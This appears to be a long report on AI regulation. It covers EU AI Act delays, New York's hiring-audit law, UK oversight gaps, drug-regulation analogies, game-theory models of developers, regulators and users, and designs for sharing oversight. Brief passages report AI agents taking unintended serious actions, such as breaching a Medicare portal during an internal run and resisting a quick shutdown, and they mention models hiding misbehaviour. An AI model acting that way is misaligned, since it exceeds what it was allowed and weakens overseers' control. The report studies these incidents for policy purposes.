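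Even a parliament that can summon witnesses depends on insiders. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing of the inquiry behind *Guardrails for growth*. Members heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of four developers, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

### Scarce skills and missing tools

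Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build expertise quickly. Three years after the institute was founded, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls it an internationally recognised centre for testing and research. But the committee warns that the institute's access to talent needs protection, and governments must compete with AI companies to keep the good evaluators they train.

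Even when a government has an expert AI institute, the regulators that oversee hospitals and banks also need staff who understand the AI systems used there. In Britain, many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). People harmed by AI may get no redress because no regulator covers their case.

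Expertise doesn't prevent accidents either. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to the British Parliament, described a series of summer incidents in which AI agents took serious actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the AI Security Institute had reported its own.

Regulators need some tools that no one has built. For example, several governments have promoted watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as the work of AI, but requiring watermarks by law would not make them reliable. Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current watermarking methods can do what policymakers want, or whether they will keep working as AI improves.

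### Rules that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028.

The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. They did not change the duties themselves, which cover risk management, data quality and human oversight. The start date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. High-risk systems built into products that EU law already regulates have until August 2028, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔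 여전히 부담*. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned, and developers of general-purpose models already have duties that they can meet by following a Code of Practice.

Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and a company that follows official European standards can presume that it complies. In 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and that October they adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU could pass the law but depended on these bodies to make it usable, an example of the technical deficit that Hadfield and Clark described.

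AI advances considerably during such delays. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and Narayan said that the most recent models were well above that trend. If the doubling continued through a 16-month delay, models could reliably complete tasks about nine times as long by the end of it. This measures only one skill, and a model that completes tasks nine times as long is not necessarily nine times as dangerous. But a regulator's threshold for hacking ability could easily be out of date before it takes effect.

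The delay reduces safety less if the duties were badly designed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and thinks the amendments are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. 송 reports one estimate that compliance costs about €29,300 per system per year. A small company could struggle to pay that for several systems, whatever the benefit to safety.

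Regulators can act much faster under older, more general laws than under new ones. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority used a privacy law that the EU had adopted in 2016 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. Most of the delay in regulation therefore comes from writing detailed rules for a particular technology. A general law avoids that delay but gives engineers little guidance on how to comply.

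### Models built abroad or released openly

A regulator usually has little power outside its own territory. The most advanced models come mostly from American and Chinese firms, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A country can still set conditions for selling a model to its residents. The EU does this, and few foreign companies want to give up such a large market.

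Controlling sales does not protect a country from a model that nobody sells there. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was part of an internal OpenAI run, so Australia could not have stopped it by banning a product. Samm Sacks, a technology expert quoted in *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026), says that "cyber vulnerabilities don’t map neatly onto state borders".

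Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model it hosts, but cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers. Chinese developers increasingly release models this way.

Regulators can still oversee the hospitals and banks that use such models, and prosecutors can charge people who misuse them. But this puts the burden on deployers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers already have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. A country that can regulate only deployers has little choice but to let this happen.

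### Acting on weak evidence

Regulators must also decide when to act. If they act early, they may impose burdens to prevent a danger that never appears, or choose a remedy that does not work. If they wait for strong evidence, that evidence may come from an accident. The International AI Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma". The British academic David Collingridge had described a similar problem in 1980. He argued that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee, and that by the time they are clear, people depend on the technology too much to change it easily.

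Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry £10 million and completely prevent a certain kind of accident, but nobody knows whether the danger is real. If it is, a year without the rule will cause £200 million of harm. Officials will know the truth by the end of that year and will introduce the rule only if they need it. Acting now costs £10 million either way. Waiting costs £210 million if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. On average, the two choices cost the same when the probability of danger is just under 5 percent. An expert who puts the probability at 1 percent should therefore recommend waiting, and one who puts it at 20 percent should recommend acting, even if they agree about everything else.

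A good test would make the choice easier. At a probability of 10 percent, acting costs £10 million and waiting costs £21 million on average. If a £1 million test could reliably reveal the danger in advance, the average cost would fall to £2 million, because officials would need the rule only one time in ten. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why early evidence can be worth far more than it costs. A regulator needs the developer's model and a working test to get that evidence. Nobody yet has a reliable test for dangers such as a model that hides its misbehaviour.

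### What happened to New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, has given researchers an unusual chance to watch a regulator at work. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use an automated tool to choose among candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

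The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, which is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

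In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find, and by November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track job applicants.

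These numbers do not show that most employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered a survey said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no duty to publish one.

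Under better rules, an employer's failure to publish an audit could be useful evidence. Economists showed in 1981 that if buyers know a seller has relevant information and the seller cannot lie, the buyers will treat silence as bad news, which pushes even mediocre sellers to disclose. A public register of employers that use these tools would put similar pressure on those that publish no audit. New York has no such register, so an employer that publishes no audit may simply not use the tools.

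Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

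Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool rejected all of them. The true ratio is still 0.9 if half of them were women, but it falls to 0.64 if they all were. An auditor who leaves these applicants out cannot tell which is the case. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8.

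The city did little to fill these gaps. It relied mainly on complaints, but job seekers rarely know that a tool has rejected them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, tested the complaint system by telephone. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They add that complaints were extremely rare and that the department had not examined why.

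The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. City officials had taken the list of companies from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review covered only employers that had already published something. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped, so a lack of expertise does not fully explain its failure.

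Some of the other problems were outside the department's control. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and the city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors usually don't have access to the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

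Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools, even without enforcement. It is unknown whether this reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires audits of them.

### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has the opposite problem from New York, with an expert institute but no law on frontier AI to enforce. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and developers choose whether to let it test their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee disclosure of incidents or access to new models before release. The arrangement also does not guarantee that anything will happen when the institute considers a model less safe than its developer does.

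The committee lists ten gaps, which fall into three groups.

| What the state lacks | Gaps the committee identified |
|---|---|
| A decision about acceptable risk | Definitions of harms and risk thresholds |
| Knowledge | Legal access to models; independent verification of safety claims; safety evidence before release; mandatory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Control | Rules for training, containment and internal use; power to halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; liability and redress |

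Parliament could fill most of these gaps with new laws, so they are weak evidence that regulators must always lack power. But half of the gaps concern knowledge, which would still have to come from developers and their employees. Officials with a right of access can examine only the models that developers have built and the records they have kept, and no one can independently verify a safety claim without methods for determining whether it is true.

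The committee's report, published five weeks after the inquiry's first hearing, usefully identifies which powers Britain lacks but does not test how well those powers would work. The committee proposes combining targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation, rather than having the state act alone.

### Weak capacity as a political choice

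Much of this evidence comes from governments that spent little or asked for little. A reasonable reply is that governments should hire more experts, give them legal access to models, and make developers prove that a model is safe before using or selling it. On this view, a poorly funded city department is weak evidence of the limits of regulation.

New York's experience supports part of this reply. In its response to the Comptroller, the department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It also said it had no evidence of widespread violations, but an agency that waits for complaints and misses most of them would have little evidence either way. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

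A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has since increased the department's budget, staff and technical capacity. It now has a research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The department must currently complete a lengthy rule-making process before it can challenge an "unconscionable" business practice, but a bill introduced in November would let it act sooner. Politicians could evidently do something about the earlier shortage of resources, but it is too early to say whether they have fixed the enforcement of Local Law 144.

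Legal access would let officials check what a company has told them. Putting the burden of proof on developers would ease the evidence dilemma, because a company that wants to sell its product could no longer benefit from a lack of evidence. Kelsey used this advantage against thalidomide. But the developer would also be the one producing the evidence.

### Who runs the trials

The company that wants to sell a new drug, rather than the FDA, normally pays for the patient trials and runs them or hires someone to do so. The trials usually begin with a small group to check for obvious dangers and end with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA reviews the plans before human trials begin, can inspect the trial sites, examines the data and may refuse approval. Company fees fund much of this review, which makes some critics worry about regulatory capture.

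Even after a regulator approves a product, the decisive safety evidence may come from the company. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a company trial of Vioxx for preventing bowel growths showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. Earlier studies had raised concerns. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

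A government could run every test itself, or even build the models. If it built them, it would know as much as a developer but would also have a developer's interest in defending its own work. Public ownership did not make the National Coal Board adopt the safer way of working that researchers had found in Durham. State testing would be a useful check on company testing, but if it replaced company testing, the government would lose the knowledge of the people who built the model.

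Approval before sale would also come too late for some dangers of AI. Thalidomide reached about 20,000 American patients even though Kelsey never approved it, because the company gave tablets to more than a thousand doctors as part of a supposed trial. In 1962 Congress responded by tightening control over drug trials as well as sales. AI can also cause harm before it is sold, as in the Medicare breach, which happened during an internal run. Unlike a pill, a model can also change after approval, when its developer updates it or a customer connects it to new tools.

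Oversight of training needs someone who can watch a model at all hours and stop it quickly. In September, even OpenAI's staff took hours to stop an agent that the company's monitoring had flagged within minutes. A regulator could set a maximum response time, inspect the monitoring and fine the company for exceeding the limit. But in the first minutes of an escape, the regulator would still depend on the company's staff to notice the warning and act.

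## What do game-theory models show about developers, regulators and users?

A regulator that relies on a company's staff to report problems must still decide how closely to check the company. Checking costs money and is most worthwhile when many companies break the rules, but companies break fewer rules when they expect a check. Users influence both sides, because a product nobody trusts earns nothing. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on one another in this way. The earlier example of two firms that both skimp on monitoring was a small game with no regulator or users.

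Evolutionary game theory models populations whose members meet at random, receive a payoff from each meeting, and sometimes copy a member of their own population who is doing better. The players need not work out their best move. Strategies with higher payoffs therefore spread through copying. If safe developers get higher payoffs than careless ones, their share of the developer population grows, and it grows faster when the gap is wider. A mix of strategies is stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance.

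### A game with three kinds of player

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to AI. Each interaction in the model involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts and uses the AI system or does without it. The developer either builds safely or cuts corners, and the regulator either enforces the rules or is lax. The table shows what each party receives when the user trusts the system.

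| Developer | Regulator | User receives | Developer receives | Regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds safely | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Builds safely | Is lax | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Cuts corners | Enforces | ε·b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Cuts corners | Is lax | ε·b_U | b_P | b_R |

A safe system is worth b_U to the user, and an unsafe one is worth a fraction ε (epsilon) of that, where ε is negative if the system does more harm than good. The developer earns b_P from the sale, pays an extra c_P if it makes the system safe, and loses u if a regulator punishes it. The regulator receives funding of b_R when someone uses the system, pays c_R to enforce the rules, and pays a further v to carry out a punishment. If the user does not trust the system, there is no sale, funding or punishment, but a developer that made its system safe has still spent c_P, and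 a regulator that enforces the rules has still spent c_R.

### When each choice pays

Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who build safely, and z the share of regulators who enforce. A user who trusts receives a benefit of b_U from a safe developer and ε·b_U from an unsafe one, so users gain on average from trusting when y + ε(1 − y) > 0. If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good (ε = −1), more than half of developers must build safely for users to gain on average. If an unsafe system is still slightly useful (ε > 0), users always gain from trusting.

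A developer who cuts corners always saves c_P. The penalty u applies only when the user trusts the system and the regulator enforces, which happens in a share x·z of meetings. Building safely therefore pays when

u·x·z > c_P.

Users cannot tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, so both sell equally well. Sales therefore do not appear in this condition, and the threat of punishment is a developer's only incentive to be safe.

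A regulator that enforces receives the same funding as a lax one, but it spends c_R every time, plus v whenever a trusting user has met an unsafe developer. Its payoff is therefore lower than the lax regulator's by c_R + x(1 − y)v. The penalty u does not appear in this difference, so the regulator is always worse off enforcing, however harsh the penalty.

Suppose safety costs a developer 1, the penalty for unsafe development is 4, and 90 percent of users trust AI. Building safely is the better choice when the expected penalty, 4 × 0.9 × the share of regulators who enforce, is greater than 1, so at least about 28 percent of regulators must enforce. If 40 percent enforce at first, the expected penalty is 1.44 and safe development spreads. But lax regulators save money, so other regulators copy them. Once fewer than 28 percent enforce, developers start building unsafely again. Raising the penalty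 to 40 lowers the threshold to about 3 percent, which only delays the collapse. Eventually no regulator enforces and no developer builds safely. Users keep using unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise abandon it.

Alalawi and colleagues more or less assume this result, since the table includes no reward for regulators who enforce. The baseline is mainly useful for asking what kind of reward would change the outcome.

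### Paying regulators to catch violators

The first remedy is a government reward, b_fo, for each violator that a regulator catches. Regulators then gain from enforcing when x(1 − y)(b_fo − v) is greater than c_R. If enforcement costs 1, the reward is worth 5 after the cost of punishing, and 90 percent of users still trust, regulators gain from enforcing as long as more than about 22 percent of developers cut corners.

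Rewarding regulators for finding violators weakens enforcement when developers comply, because regulators find fewer violators, earn fewer rewards and stop enforcing. Developers notice that nobody is checking and cut corners, so regulators can earn rewards by enforcing again. Some of the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues settled into this cycle, while users kept trusting AI. In others, too few users trusted AI at the start, which left regulators with no violations to earn rewards from. Those simulations ended with no users using AI, no regulators enforcing the rules and no developers building safely.

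When every user trusts, the game becomes an older one between inspectors and potential offenders, with a paradox that the political scientist George Tsebelis made famous. The offence rate cycles around a level that depends on the inspectors' costs and rewards, not on the penalty. In the example, that level is about 22 percent whether the penalty is 4 or 16. The higher penalty only reduces the share of regulators who need to enforce, from 28 to 7 percent.

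This paradox depends partly on treating the populations as infinitely large. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated limited numbers of players, so that chance could eliminate a strategy altogether. Heavy penalties did tend to eliminate crime in these simulations, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from the offence. Moderate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, however, the size of the penalty made no difference. If crime was rare at the start, inspecting was not worthwhile, so the few inspectors stopped inspecting and crime took over.

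The frontier AI industry has few developers, so models with a finite number of players suit it better than models with an infinite number. But players in these simulations could only copy one another, so a strategy that disappeared could never return. A real company can start cutting corners at any time, even if none of its competitors do.

### Users who withhold trust from lax regulators

The second remedy gives users information about regulators. In this version a user either refuses AI altogether or uses it only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator now loses its funding, because nobody uses the systems it oversees. The advantage of enforcing becomes

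b_R·x + (b_fo − v)·x(1 − y) − c_R.

When every developer complies, y is 1 and the middle term disappears, along with any reward for catching violators. But the first term remains, so the regulator still gains from enforcing if b_R·x is greater than c_R. With funding of 2, an enforcement cost of 1 and 90 percent of users willing to trust, a regulator gains 1.8 by keeping its reputation and spends 1. It therefore keeps enforcing even when there is nobody to punish, which breaks the cycle.

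Even within the model, the remedy can fail. With these numbers, the funding covers the cost of enforcement only if more than half of users are willing to trust. When Alalawi and colleagues set the cost of enforcement above the funding, conditional trust no longer secured safe development, and it reduced the use of AI where even an unsafe system would have brought users a small benefit. Because cost matters so much, they recommend that governments invest in their own capacity to assess AI and help users find out which regulators are reliable.

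Real users rarely have this information. New York's job seekers seldom knew that an automated tool had rejected them, let alone how well the city was enforcing its law. The model also assumes that a regulator's funding rises with the use of AI and that its reputation is accurate. If its reputation could be wrong, this funding would give the regulator a motive to appear stricter than it is.

A less obvious assumption is that users trust either conditionally or not at all, never blindly, and that they can find out about the regulator without effort. Yet once every regulator enforces and every developer complies, a user who stops checking does just as well as one who continues, and better if checking takes any effort. Later models, many by the same researchers, examine who would do the checking and what happens when they stop.

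### Journalists and experts as investigators

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators as a fourth population. A commentator either pays to investigate and gives a correct recommendation, or saves the money and guesses. Correct recommendations improve the commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Suppose a guess is wrong half the time, and a commentator gains 3 from a correct recommendation and loses 1 from a wrong one. If all users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than 2, because half the time it turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 3. If only half of users follow the advice, it must cost less than 1.

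In the model, commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. When they investigate developers, an unsafe developer loses its sales, so building safely pays as long as safety costs less than a sale is worth. Regulators then stop enforcing because enforcement is unnecessary. When commentators investigate regulators, they provide the information that conditional trust requires. Safe development then also requires that the penalty exceed the cost of safety and that funding cover the cost of enforcement. Both arrangements fail if good investigations are too expensive. They may well be for AI, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a developer.

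Press coverage can influence developers. In May 2024 Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, and Google adjusted the feature after the story spread. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) uses this case to introduce a model with no regulator. Users in the model can pay to follow a careful news source, follow a careless one for free, trust every product or trust none.

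When the model allows users to trust blindly, the cycle returns. Users who follow careful reporting make safe development profitable. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for the reporting and trust every product. Developers then exploit that trust by cutting corners, which makes careful reporting valuable again.

Some populations never reach the cycle. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than 1.1 million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 percent collapsed, ending with only unsafe products and no users. That share counts every starting mix as equally likely, so it is not a forecast. Small differences could decide the outcome. In one setting, the cycle continued if 50 percent of developers were safe at the start, but the population collapsed if only 45 percent were. Simulated populations escaped the collapse when their members occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

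### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, a user and a developer interact repeatedly, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users always adopt the system and never check, while others never adopt it. A third type checks every time and leaves after a bad result. A fourth cuts back to occasional checks after several good results, and a fifth becomes suspicious after several bad ones and stays that way.

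In one example, a user's business is worth 4 per round to the developer, safety costs 0.5 per round, the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1, and the relationship lasts up to ten rounds. A safe developer averages 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer averages 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. If these are the only two kinds of user, cutting corners is more profitable only when more than about 89 percent of them never check. This means that about one user in nine checking is enough to keep developers from cutting corners, even with a penalty far below the cost of safety. But because so few users need to check, each has a reason to leave it to others.

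In their simulations, all developers became safe when checks cost little. When a check cost an eighth of the benefit of a safe system, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost a quarter, users stopped checking, then developers cut corners, and finally users abandoned AI.

Bashir and colleagues identify three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that nearly everyone uses, and safe AI that nearly everyone uses. The safe outcome is stable on its own only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The populations are more likely to reach it if checking is affordable. They conclude that governments should impose meaningful penalties and make checking cheaper, for example through independent evaluations and standard documentation.

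The model has no regulators making choices, so it leaves out the problem of getting them to enforce rules. Each developer is also either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. This excludes the most obvious threat to such users, a company that behaves well until its customers relax and then cuts corners.

### Language models in the three roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used AI agents instead of equations to study the three-party game. They gave the game's payoffs to two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and had copies of the same model play the user, the developer and the regulator. The agents were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts.

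The two models also behaved differently. When trust was conditional in single games, the GPT-4o agents trusted and complied more, but the Mistral agents stopped trusting, complying and enforcing. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents fell and then recovered.

Language models might in principle capture habits and suspicions that equations omit, but these results are better evidence about the two models tested than about regulation. The models behaved so differently in the same game that they cannot both be good substitutes for people, and Buscemi and colleagues compared them with the theory, not with human players. Both models are also long out of date. The researchers warn against automating governance.

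### What the models leave out

These models can show what follows from a given set of incentives. For example, the developer's condition multiplies u, x and z together, so even a huge fine has no effect if nobody enforces it, whatever the other values are. The models cannot measure the real costs and penalties, or test whether companies and agencies respond to them as the equations assume. Alalawi and colleagues call for tests against real-world evidence.

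The most serious omission is harm to people who never chose to use AI. In the three-party game, a person who does not use the system always receives a payoff of zero, even in a catastrophe. The penalty also depends on use, so a developer could never be punished for an accident before release. Patients whose data was behind Australia's Medicare portal were not taking part in OpenAI's internal run, and no customer could have prevented the breach by withholding trust. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to immediate users.

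*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers models of this kind, suggests that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. If so, it would matter less that the models leave out everyone else. But the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both affected outsiders, which is evidence against relying on that suggestion.

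The models also assume many similar developers, none of which can affect the whole market. Alalawi and colleagues simulated finite populations of 100 developers and 100 regulators, but only a handful of firms build frontier models, and a country may have only one regulator for them. A single regulator has no local peers to copy, although z could represent the share of cases in which it enforces.

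Market structure can change the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a dominant provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider may invest too little in safety because it cannot charge the agencies for the full value of its improvements. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer costly accidents can take business from its rivals.

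This seems to contradict the two-firm argument that competitors provide too little safety, but the two models differ in who bears the harm from accidents. In Tsoy's model, accidents damage the agency's own reputation or bring it a fine, whereas in the two-firm example most of the harm falls on others. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, for which the two-firm example is a better guide.

Finally, every regulator in the three-party game acts in its own interest. Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide without being offered a bounty, and a sense of duty like hers is easy to add to the equations. If a regulator values doing its job properly at more than c_R + x(1 − y)v, enforcing is the better strategy even in the baseline, and the collapse never starts. Alalawi and colleagues justify the assumption of self-interest by pointing to governments that delegate enforcement to profit-seeking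 audit firms. Their pessimistic baseline therefore applies more directly to the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose than to a public agency with staff like Kelsey.

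## How can rule-making, testing and enforcement be divided between companies and the state?

Even the FDA, where Kelsey worked, left drug trials to manufacturers. Dividing the work on AI means deciding who sets the goal, who writes the detailed rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who punishes those that do not. The table compares five designs, some from academic research and some from AI companies.

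| Design | Who sets the goal | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive regulation | The state | The state, or the company with the state's approval | State inspectors, with help from public-interest groups | The state, in steps from persuasion to loss of licence |
| Management-based regulation | The state | The company, in a plan for its own risks | The company, then the state, which reviews the plan and records | The state |
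| Regulatory markets | The state | Competing private regulators with a state licence | The private regulator, which the state audits | The private regulator, which can itself lose its licence |
| Supervised standards body | The legislature and a supervising agency | The industry's body, if the agency approves | The body's own staff | The body for lesser violations, the agency for major ones |
| Layered testing | The state | The state, drawing on industry standards | The company, an outside assessor and the government | The state |

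In all five designs, public authorities set the goal, which should limit the democratic deficit. The designs differ mainly in who writes the detailed rules and who does the checking, the two tasks for which governments most need outside knowledge. A country can also combine designs. For example, responsive regulation is mostly a theory about when to punish, so a regulator could use it with any of the other four.

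### Escalating sanctions

Regulators have long argued over whether to persuade companies or punish them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite recommended persuading first and punishing only if that fails. A regulator starts by discussing the problem with the company. If the company does nothing, the regulator warns it, then fines it, then prosecutes it, then suspends and finally withdraws its licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid, with discussion at the wide base, because they expected most cases to end there.

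A hypothetical example shows why intermediate sanctions matter. Suppose fixing a fault costs a developer $10 million, and the regulator's only sanction is to withdraw a licence worth $1 billion. An agency is unlikely to close a major company over one fault, so if the developer puts the chance at 0.5 percent, its expected loss is $5 million and ignoring the regulator is cheaper. If the regulator can also impose a $20 million fine, which the developer considers 80 percent likely, the expected cost of the fine is $16 million and fixing the fault is cheaper. The threat to the licence is still useful because it gives the company a reason to pay the fine.

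The regulator also has to detect violations and deal with the same companies often enough for them to learn the consequences of refusal. Repeated contact would be easy in frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, but detecting violations would be much harder.

Some of the evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. In a 1994 paper, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance improved over about two years where inspectors made clear that they disapproved of violations but treated managers with respect. Compliance got worse where inspectors treated managers as wrongdoers, and tolerant inspectors also got poorer results than firm but respectful ones. This supports the idea that a regulator can be strict without being hostile. But an inspector can see most of what matters by walking through a nursing home, and nobody can inspect a frontier model that directly.

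Starting with persuasion is risky because a company's first violation may be a catastrophe. But Ayres and Braithwaite treat persuasion only as the usual starting point, and a regulator may start with a tougher measure when the stakes justify it. For AI, a government could decide in advance which test results lead directly to a suspension.

Governments may also hesitate to ban a model that their own departments use, which would make the top of the pyramid an empty threat. But American officials have shown that they will sometimes impose severe sanctions anyway. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, after which the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, but companies had no published procedure explaining what would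 trigger such sanctions or how to get them lifted.

### Plans that companies write and the state reviews

A safety rule can require a factory to install certain equipment or achieve a certain result. Management-based regulation instead requires the factory to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer recommended this approach where companies differ too much for one technical rule and the state cannot easily measure the result. Coglianese and Colton Crum argued in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that AI meets both conditions. Their title compares management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while somebody stays responsible for it, rather than to guardrails, which suit a road whose route the engineers know.

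The best-known example is a food safety system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A sausage maker lists the ways bacteria could survive, identifies a step that can kill them, such as cooking, and sets a minimum temperature for it. The company also decides in advance what to do with a batch that falls short, then records the temperature of every batch. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt such plans. Its inspectors had relied mostly on looking at, touching and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria.

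The rate of *Campylobacter* infections then fell by 27 percent and that of *Salmonella* by 15 percent between 1996 and 2001, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in the areas it monitored. These figures have no comparison group, and the same regulation also set limits for *Salmonella*, so the planning requirement may explain only part of the decline.

Research on toxic chemicals provides a better test. During the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic substances, but did not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear (2007) compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, about 31,000 in all. Releases fell by roughly 30 percent more where the law required a plan, but the effect lasted only about six years. The plants may have run out of cheap improvements, or planning may have become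 routine paperwork. The companies also reported their own releases, so changes in how they reported could explain some of the reduction.

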